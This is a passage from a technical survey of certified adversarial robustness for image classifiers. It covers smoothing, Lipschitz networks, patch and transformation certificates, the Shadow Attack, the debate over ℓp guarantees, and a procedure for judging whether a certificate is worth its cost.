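When the two shares are equal, this radius is √2 times the usual one for the same noise level. An attacker has to overcome both votes, and a perturbation that changes both halves by the same amount is √2 times as large as the change to either half.

The advantage is a constant factor of about 1.41 at any image size, so it does not remove the dependence on dimension. The drawback is that each network receives only half of the pixels. For features much larger than a pixel, half of the pixels with noise σ contain about as much information as all of them with noise √2 × σ, and ordinary smoothing with that heavier noise certifies the same radius.

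The measured gains on ImageNet are modest. On 500 photographs, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose from 48.4% to 52.0% for networks trained on noisy images, and from 54.0% to 58.4% for networks also trained to give consistent predictions. At radius 1, the gains were 0.4 and 1.9 percentage points. The paper lists 0% for ordinary smoothing at radius 2, but only because it tested noise levels up to 0.5, which are too low to certify that radius with 100,000 noisy copies of each image.

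With a diffusion denoiser, the figure at radius 0.5 rose from 46.2% to 53.4%, but the higher figure is not proven. The proof requires each vote to depend on only one of the two noisy half-images. To make denoising more effective, Xia and colleagues joined the halves before giving them to the diffusion model, so a change to one half can affect both votes. They justify this by assuming that an attack on the classifier hardly influences the denoiser.

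### Why Lipschitz networks underfit

Lipschitz networks do not use noise, but their radii are even smaller. Their main problem is underfitting, meaning they classify even their training images poorly.

Lipschitz networks can underfit because certification requires a large margin. For a certified radius of 1, a 1-Lipschitz network must score the correct class 1.41 ahead of the others, and it cannot magnify small differences between images to reach that margin. A low Lipschitz constant alone does not cause underfitting, since dividing all the scores of an ordinary network by a large enough number makes it 1-Lipschitz without changing its predictions.

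Many ImageNet classes differ mainly in fine detail. If two pictures of dogs from different classes differ only in the texture of the fur, by 0.02 (five grey levels) on each of 10,000 colour values, the ℓ2 distance between them is 2. An ordinary network can turn this difference into a large gap between the scores, but no classifier can label both correctly with a certified radius above 1. The network also has to recognise the texture in any position and lighting, while ignoring other differences that are much larger in the ℓ2 norm.

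More classes make training harder. If all the wrong classes have the same score, the correct class needs a margin of 4.4 to reach a probability of 90% with ten classes, and 9.1 with 1,000. Changing the temperature of the loss scales both numbers equally, so the thousand-class problem still needs about twice the margin.

Measurements support parts of this explanation. LipNeXt's clean accuracy falls when it is trained for a larger radius, and larger versions of the model have higher certified accuracy, so the larger margin and a lack of capacity both contribute. The idea that fine detail is the main obstacle is still a conjecture. A loose bound on the network's sensitivity can also make the certified radius smaller than the true one.

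### Whether the classes are too close together

If two images with different labels are a distance D apart, no classifier can label both correctly with certified radii above D/2, because the image halfway between them would need two labels. Small distances between classes would therefore limit the radii that any method could certify.

The reverse is also true for a finite training set. For two classes A and B, define

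f(x) = (distance from x to the nearest B image − distance from x to the nearest A image) / 2

and predict A when f is positive. This function is 1-Lipschitz. It labels every training image correctly, with a certified radius of half the distance to the nearest image of the other class. It is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which would do poorly on new photographs, but it proves that a limit on sensitivity does not by itself prevent a perfect fit to well-separated images.

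ImageNet photographs of different classes appear to be far enough apart to allow a certified radius of 3. Two images of different classes limit the radius to 1 only if they are within a distance of 2, which is an average difference of 1.3 grey levels per colour value, and the corresponding difference for a radius of 3 is 3.9 levels. Photographs this similar would look like copies of the same picture.

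Typical distances between photographs are much larger. With a standard deviation of 0.23 per colour value, two unrelated photographs are about 120 apart. Two photographs that share a white background and differ only in an object covering a tenth of the picture are still 37 apart if the colour values in that tenth differ by 0.3 on average. That would allow a radius of about 18, half that distance.

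These are estimates, and a search through all pairs of ImageNet photographs would probably find a few near-duplicates with different labels. But such pairs would have to be very common to explain why LipNeXt certifies only 22.4% of images at radius 1. The distance between photographs is therefore unlikely to explain the small radii. It is harder to find a classifier that also gives large margins on new photographs.

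### When a larger radius includes a different object

The photographs in a data set are a tiny sample of all possible images, so the nearest image of another class may be much closer to a given photograph than any other photograph in the set. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr et al., 2020) distinguishes two ways a classifier can fail. It can be too sensitive and change its answer when the object stays the same, or too invariant and keep its answer when the object changes. A certificate rules out only excessive sensitivity, and if its radius is large enough to include images of another class, it guarantees that the classifier mislabels them.

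Suppose a classifier correctly labels a photograph of a ladybird on a leaf, with a certified radius of 7. If the ladybird is 12 by 12 pixels and differs from the leaf by 0.3 per colour value on average, replacing it with leaf takes a perturbation of about 6.2, which is within the radius. The certificate therefore proves that the classifier will still label the picture "ladybird" after the ladybird is gone. The proof is valid and the photograph counts towards certified accuracy, but the guaranteed label is wrong for the altered picture.

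At a radius of 3, an attacker could paint over an object of about 6 by 6 pixels with the same contrast, or one of 60 by 60 pixels that differs from its background by eight grey levels. Few ImageNet photographs have a main object this small or faint, so the problem should be rare at the radii that researchers now certify. It can arise at smaller radii on small, simple images. On handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, a radius of 1.58 lets an attacker change ten pixels by half of their range, which might close the top of a 4 and make it look like a 9.

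In the ℓ∞ norm, every possible image is within 0.5 of a uniformly grey one, so no classifier can certify images of two different classes at a larger radius. The benchmark radius of 4/255 is about 32 times smaller than this limit. On ImageNet, the possibility that a perturbation changes the correct label therefore limits how far certified radii should grow, but it does not explain why they are so small today.

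## Deciding whether a certificate covers the threat at hand

Attackers of real image systems are rarely limited to changing pixels by a fraction of a grey level. They can put a sticker on a road sign, rotate or recolour a picture before uploading it, or visibly repaint part of it. A sticker that covers 32 by 32 pixels and changes each colour value by 0.3 has an ℓ2 norm of about 17, and brightening a whole 224 by 224 picture by 0.1 has a norm of 39. The largest certified radii in ImageNet papers are about 3, so these attacks need certificates designed for them.

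### Patches

In a patch attack, the attacker can change one region of the image in any way but leaves the rest alone. PatchCleanser, which Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal published in 2022, defends against this by covering parts of the picture. The defender chooses a set of masks such that any patch of the permitted size fits entirely under at least one of them, then labels a picture as follows:

1. Classify one copy of the picture per mask. If all the labels agree, return that label.
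2. If they disagree, take each copy with a minority label, add every mask to it in turn, and classify the results.
3. If a minority label stays the same under every second mask, return it. Otherwise return the majority label.

An image is certified if the network labels it correctly under every pair of masks. This is enough because, if an attacker adds a patch, one mask hides it completely. The copy with that mask looks the same as it would without the attack, so it gets the correct label and keeps it under every second mask. A copy with a wrong label must still show the patch, so its label changes to the correct one when a second mask hides the patch, and the wrong label is rejected.

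*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) lists PatchCleanser's results on ImageNet with a vision transformer. PatchCleanser certifies 66.4% of pictures against a patch covering 1% of the pixels, 62.1% against 2% (about 32 by 32 pixels) and 59.0% against 3%. Clean accuracy is about 84%, less than a percentage point below the undefended network's. The proof assumes a single square patch of at most the stated size, anywhere in the picture.

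These results depend on a network that recognises partly covered objects. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) applied PatchCleanser to ordinary traffic-sign classifiers and certified only 1.7% and 4.8% of the pictures against a 2.4% patch. Training the same networks on masked pictures raised these figures to 53.5% and 60.0%. Each picture took 666 runs of the network, because 36 masks produce 36 copies with one mask and 630 with two.

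Lyu and colleagues' own method uses only one round of masks and reports 75.5% at a patch size of 2%, but this figure is doubtful. Their theorems prove that at least k masks cover every possible patch, but they don't prove that the vote over the masked copies returns the correct label. When the copies disagree, the rule returns a class that appears exactly k times. With k = 6, an attacker could leave the correct class with seven votes and give a wrong class six, and the rule would return the wrong class. Until there is a proof for the voting rule, 62.1% is the safer figure. The method also needs 1,176 masked copies in this setting, by Lyu and colleagues' formula, so it isn't clearly faster.

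PatchCleanser certifies clean pictures, but a deployed system may receive pictures that already carry a patch. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove in *MRCert* that if a patch changes the label of a certified picture, the patched picture cannot pass the same test. The copy whose mask hides the patch gets the original label and the unmasked picture gets a different one, so the labels cannot all agree.

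MRCert solves this by using up to four masks at once. The table shows its results on ImageNet, in percent.

| Patch size | Clean accuracy | Clean pictures certified | Certified along with all their patched versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 by 16 pixels | 81.3 | 57.8 | 38.7 |
| 32 by 32 pixels | 81.3 | 39.5 | 15.6 |

An earlier masking method can certify a clean picture against two patches only if the picture passes the test behind the last column, so protection against two patches is much weaker than against one. Neither of the earlier methods that Zhou and colleagues tested certified any pictures against two patches of 48 by 48 pixels. Certifying all 50,000 ImageNet test pictures took MRCert 34 hours on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds each.

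### Rotations and colour changes

Changes of lighting or camera angle affect every pixel, so masking part of the image cannot remove them. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) reports that random brightness changes of up to 40% reduced an ordinary ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 74.4% to 21.8%. The paper's defence is a form of randomized smoothing that randomizes the transformation instead of individual pixels.

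To certify against brightness changes, smoothing adds a single random number to all the colour values in each noisy copy. If that number has a standard deviation of s, the usual smoothing formula applies in one dimension, and no brightness shift smaller than sΦ⁻¹(pA) can change the outcome of the vote. With s = 0.6, certifying shifts of up to 0.4 requires only 75% of the vote. A shift of 0.4 has an ℓ2 norm of 155, about 50 times the largest ordinary radii. The certificate can be this large because it covers only one of the 150,528 directions in which the picture can change.

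The proof requires that two brightness changes in a row equal a single brightness change. This holds exactly only if the software does not clip pixel values to the range 0 to 1. Contrast changes, image shifts and Gaussian blurs can also be combined in this way.

Rotation lacks this property because software has to estimate the rotated picture's pixel values from neighbouring ones, so rotating by 10 degrees and then by 20 gives a slightly different picture from rotating by 30. Li and colleagues therefore test many angles, calculate how much the picture can change between one tested angle and the next, and use an ordinary ℓ2 certificate to cover that difference. Their method certifies 30.4% of ImageNet pictures for rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction.

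*General Lipschitz* (2023) certifies about 62% of ImageNet pictures against combined changes in contrast (multiplied by 0.6 to 1.4) and brightness (shifted by up to 0.4). *GSmooth* (2022) extends smoothing to pixelation and other kinds of blur, but certified accuracy is lower for these. Several earlier methods in its comparison cannot certify some of the transformations at all.

### Why the certificates do not add up

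The table collects the ImageNet results, with *DensePure*'s ℓ2 certificate for comparison.

| What the attacker may do | Limit | Certified accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change every pixel slightly | ℓ2 norm of 0.5 | 77.8% | *DensePure* |
| Add one square patch | 2% of the pixels | 62.1% | PatchCleanser |
| Change contrast and brightness | factor 0.6 to 1.4, shift of 0.4 | about 62% | *General Lipschitz* |
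| Rotate the picture | 30 degrees either way | 30.4% | Li and colleagues |

A system with all four certificates would still have no guarantee against somewho adds a sticker and also darkens the picture. The patch proof requires everything outside the patch to stay the same, but darkening changes it. The brightness proof doesn't apply either, because it requires the same shift at every pixel and the sticker changes some pixels differently. Each combination needs its own proof, such as the one *General Lipschitz* provides for contrast and brightness together.

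The certificates in the table also belong to different classifiers. *General Lipschitz* fine-tunes a separate network for each type of transformation, which takes 3 to 18 hours on one graphics card. PatchCleanser chooses a label by comparing masked copies of the image, while smoothing counts votes over noisy or transformed copies. If a system ran all of these and chose between their answers, an attacker could try to influence the choice, so the combined system would need its own proof.

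### Attacks that the defender did not expect

Even without a proof, robustness to one kind of change might carry over to others. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) tested this on 100 ImageNet classes in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*. They trained networks against ℓ∞ or ℓ2 perturbations, then attacked them with six kinds of change not used in training. These included elastic warping, changes to compressed JPEG data, and artificial fog and snow placed where they did the most harm.

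A score of 100 means a network resists an attack as well as the best networks trained against that attack. The table shows the results of ℓ∞ training.

| Largest ℓ∞ change in training | Clean accuracy | Score against ℓ∞ attacks | Average score against the six unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1/255 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
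| 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Training against small ℓ∞ perturbations improves a network's average robustness across attacks, but training against perturbations larger than about 8/255 makes it less robust to attacks other than ℓ∞. Measuring only ℓ∞ robustness would not reveal this decline.

Training against ℓ2 perturbations transferred better. Training with perturbations of up to 9.4 gave the best average score, 50.7, but 9.4 is far above any radius that smoothing certifies on ImageNet. Limits of 0.6 to 2.4, which are closer to the radii in certification papers, gave average scores between 27 and 40. Training against both norms at once took twice the computation and raised the best score only to 50.9.

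Kang and colleagues tested adversarially trained networks, not certified ones, so their exact scores may not apply to smoothing or Lipschitz networks. Still, their results give no reason to expect more than partial resistance to fog or warping from a certificate at ℓ2 radius 0.5.

### A wrong label with a valid certificate

An attacker allowed to make large changes can also obtain a certificate for the wrong label. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) did this to smoothed classifiers with the Shadow Attack in *Breaking certified defenses*. The attack adds smooth light and dark areas that look like natural shading but have a large ℓ2 norm. It adjusts them until the network gives hundreds of noisy copies of the image the same wrong label. In one example, the smoothed classifier certifies a picture of a black swan as a hook.

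At σ = 0.25, the attacked ImageNet images had an average certified radius of 0.31, compared with 0.30 for ordinary images, so the radius did not distinguish the two groups. The attack did worse at higher noise levels, where attacked images averaged 0.38 against 0.61 for ordinary ones at σ = 0.5, and 0.64 against 1.04 at σ = 1. Ghiasi and colleagues tried only ten of the 999 wrong classes to save computation, so a full search might find larger radii.

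These certificates are all valid, because the original swan lies outside the certified radius.

### The dispute over ℓp certificates

Researchers disagree about how much such a limited guarantee is worth. In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) defend certificates for ℓp norms, the family that includes ℓ2 and ℓ∞. They consider resistance to small perturbations a minimum requirement for security-critical systems, and they value proofs because proofs end the cycle of attack and defence over such perturbations.

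Some researchers doubt that anyone could certify robustness to all changes that preserve a picture's meaning, because nobody can define such changes formally. A second network could classify whether two pictures have the same meaning, but an attacker could fool that network too. An ℓp norm is a crude measure of similarity, but it is defined precisely enough to use in a proof.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) reply in *Position* that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure. They argue mainly that a certificate does not show whether an input is clean or attacked, since both kinds can be certified. They also worry that the word "guarantee" will lead users to neglect other protections, so that certificates become "security theater".

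Mangal and colleagues prove that if a system answers only when it can certify a radius of ε, no input it answers is an adversarial example. This seems to contradict a theorem by Cullen and colleagues that a certificate gives no information about whether someone has attacked the input.

Both are right because they make different assumptions. Mangal and colleagues assume that the attacker changed the original by at most ε, in which case the attack did not change the label. Cullen and colleagues allow larger changes, and the Shadow Attack shows that these can produce a wrong label that still receives a certificate.

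The disagreement is therefore about whether the limit on the attacker is realistic. No certificate can establish that, because the answer depends on who can alter the picture and how. The way a scanner or file format works limits the slight noise or colour rounding it introduces, but nothing stops a stranger from changing a picture by 0.5 or more before uploading it.

The case for a minimum requirement is strongest when the attacker can edit the image file. An attacker who can make large changes to the image can also make tiny ones, so a system that fails against tiny changes fails against this attacker. The case is weaker for physical attacks, since someone with a sticker cannot adjust every pixel by a third of a grey level. A system could resist stickers without any ℓ2 certificate, as PatchCleanser does. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that the ℓp threat model gives the attacker too little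 freedom in some ways and too much in others.

Cullen and colleagues' claim that ℓp methods are the basis for other certificates is better supported, since Li and colleagues' proof for rotation depends on an ℓ2 certificate. Their prediction about "security theater" concerns how people behave, and they offer no study of users to support it. They also make practical requests that follow from the problem: papers should report how much computation their methods need in comparable terms, test on data that resembles real uses, and explain what a radius means for the data in question.

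### How published certificates can help an attacker

In an earlier paper, Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Et Tu Certifications*, used certificates to find smaller adversarial perturbations. Their attack has two stages:

1. Start at the original picture. No picture within its certified radius has a different label, so skip that whole region and take a step slightly longer than the radius. Repeat from the new picture until the label changes.
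2. The picture with the wrong label has a certified radius too, and every picture within it has the same wrong label. Move back towards the original by almost that distance, and repeat to make the perturbation smaller.

The table compares this with PGD, a standard gradient attack, on smoothed ImageNet classifiers.

| | σ = 0.5, using certificates | σ = 0.5, PGD | σ = 1, using certificates | σ = 1, PGD |
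|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 63% | 82% | 52% | 91% |
| Median ℓ2 size | 1.14 | 2.05 | 1.43 | 3.42 |
| Size relative to the certified radius | 2.3 times | 3.1 times | 2.6 times | 2.9 times |
| Time per picture | 4.5 seconds | 51 seconds | 5.2 seconds | 50 seconds |

The medians overstate the new attack's advantage because they include only successful attacks, and the new attack succeeded on fewer pictures, probably the easier ones. Perturbation size relative to the certified radius is a fairer measure because it accounts for each picture's difficulty. On that measure, the new attack's perturbations are about 27% smaller at σ = 0.5 and 11% smaller at σ = 1. The new attack also takes much less time at both noise levels.

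None of this contradicts the guarantee, which only rules out successful perturbations smaller than the certified radius. The typical one here is more than twice that size. Cullen and colleagues say that their attack does not break individual certificates. It narrows the search for successful perturbations outside the certified radius, where the proof gives no guarantee.

They recommend keeping certificates secret, along with the vote shares, because anyone who knows the noise level can calculate the radius from those shares. A Lipschitz network's class scores reveal just as much. Secrecy helps only if the model itself is private, because an attacker with a copy of the network can compute the certificates. The attack in the paper already assumes access to the network's gradients, which usually means having a copy.

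### What denoising costs on other tasks

Many image systems do more than assign one label. *Beyond Classification* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2025) measured how cleaning the input with a diffusion model affects performance on four tasks. The tests used DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network, on unattacked images. The low noise setting corresponds to a σ of about 0.02 and the high one to about 1. The table gives the results for the largest version of the network.

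| Task and measure | No denoising | Low noise | High noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, accuracy | 97.5% | 98.0% | 83.5% |
| Outlining objects, overlap with the true outline | 76.9% | 77.0% | 63.2% |
| Finding pictures of the same building, average precision | 88.9% | 88.6% | 66.5% |
| Estimating distance, error (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.66 |

High noise lowered classification scores by 14 points and retrieval scores by 22, and increased the distance error by 57%. In one example, the denoiser removed a boat from the picture, and its outline disappeared too. Smaller versions of the network lost about as much.

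Low noise barely reduced accuracy, but one of the attacks still brought the smallest network's classification accuracy down to 2.2%. A certificate at this setting would be of little use anyway, because with σ = 0.02 and 10,000 unanimous votes, the largest possible radius is about 0.07.

Belousov and colleagues clean each picture once, without a vote over many noisy copies, so their results have no certificates. A vote might recover some of the lost accuracy, but it is less clear what to vote on when the output is a map of distances instead of a label.

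### A procedure for choosing

The following steps help decide whether a certificate is worth its price for a particular system.

1. Write down what the attacker can physically or digitally change. If the answer is "anything, as long as a person still recognises the object", no existing certificate is enough, and the system needs other protections such as human review.
2. Find a certificate whose permitted changes include all of these, at the right size and in combination. For an ℓ2 certificate, convert the radius to grey levels at the system's own image size.
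3. Measure certified accuracy on the system's own pictures. The traffic-sign classifiers show that a method with 62% on ImageNet can drop below 5% elsewhere without retraining.
4. Decide what happens to pictures without a certificate. PatchCleanser labels 83.9% of ImageNet pictures correctly but certifies only 62.1%, so a system that rejects uncertified pictures turns away more than a fifth of all pictures even though it labels them correctly.
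5. Estimate how often attacks occur. Suppose the undefended network has a clean accuracy of c and fails under every attack, while the defended one has a clean accuracy of d and a certified accuracy of v. The defence reduces the total number of errors if the ratio of attacked to clean pictures is above (c − d)/v.
6. Compare the certified system with an adversarially trained network, which needs only one run per picture. If its accuracy under attack is similar, the extra computation pays only for the proof.

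The result of the fifth step varies widely between methods. PatchCleanser is worth using against a 2% patch if more than about 1.4% of pictures carry an attack. For Carlini and colleagues' diffusion denoised smoothing at radius 0.5, the threshold is about 7.5% when the undefended network is their classifier without smoothing. For LipNeXt at radius 36/255, the threshold with the same undefended network is above 40%, because its clean accuracy is so much lower.

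The thresholds fall if an error under attack is worse than an ordinary one. If it is 100 times as bad, diffusion denoised smoothing becomes worthwhile once about one picture in 1,200 is attacked, not counting the eight minutes of computation per certificate. That could suit a system that checks a few valuable documents a day, provided that its attackers can only make changes too small to see.
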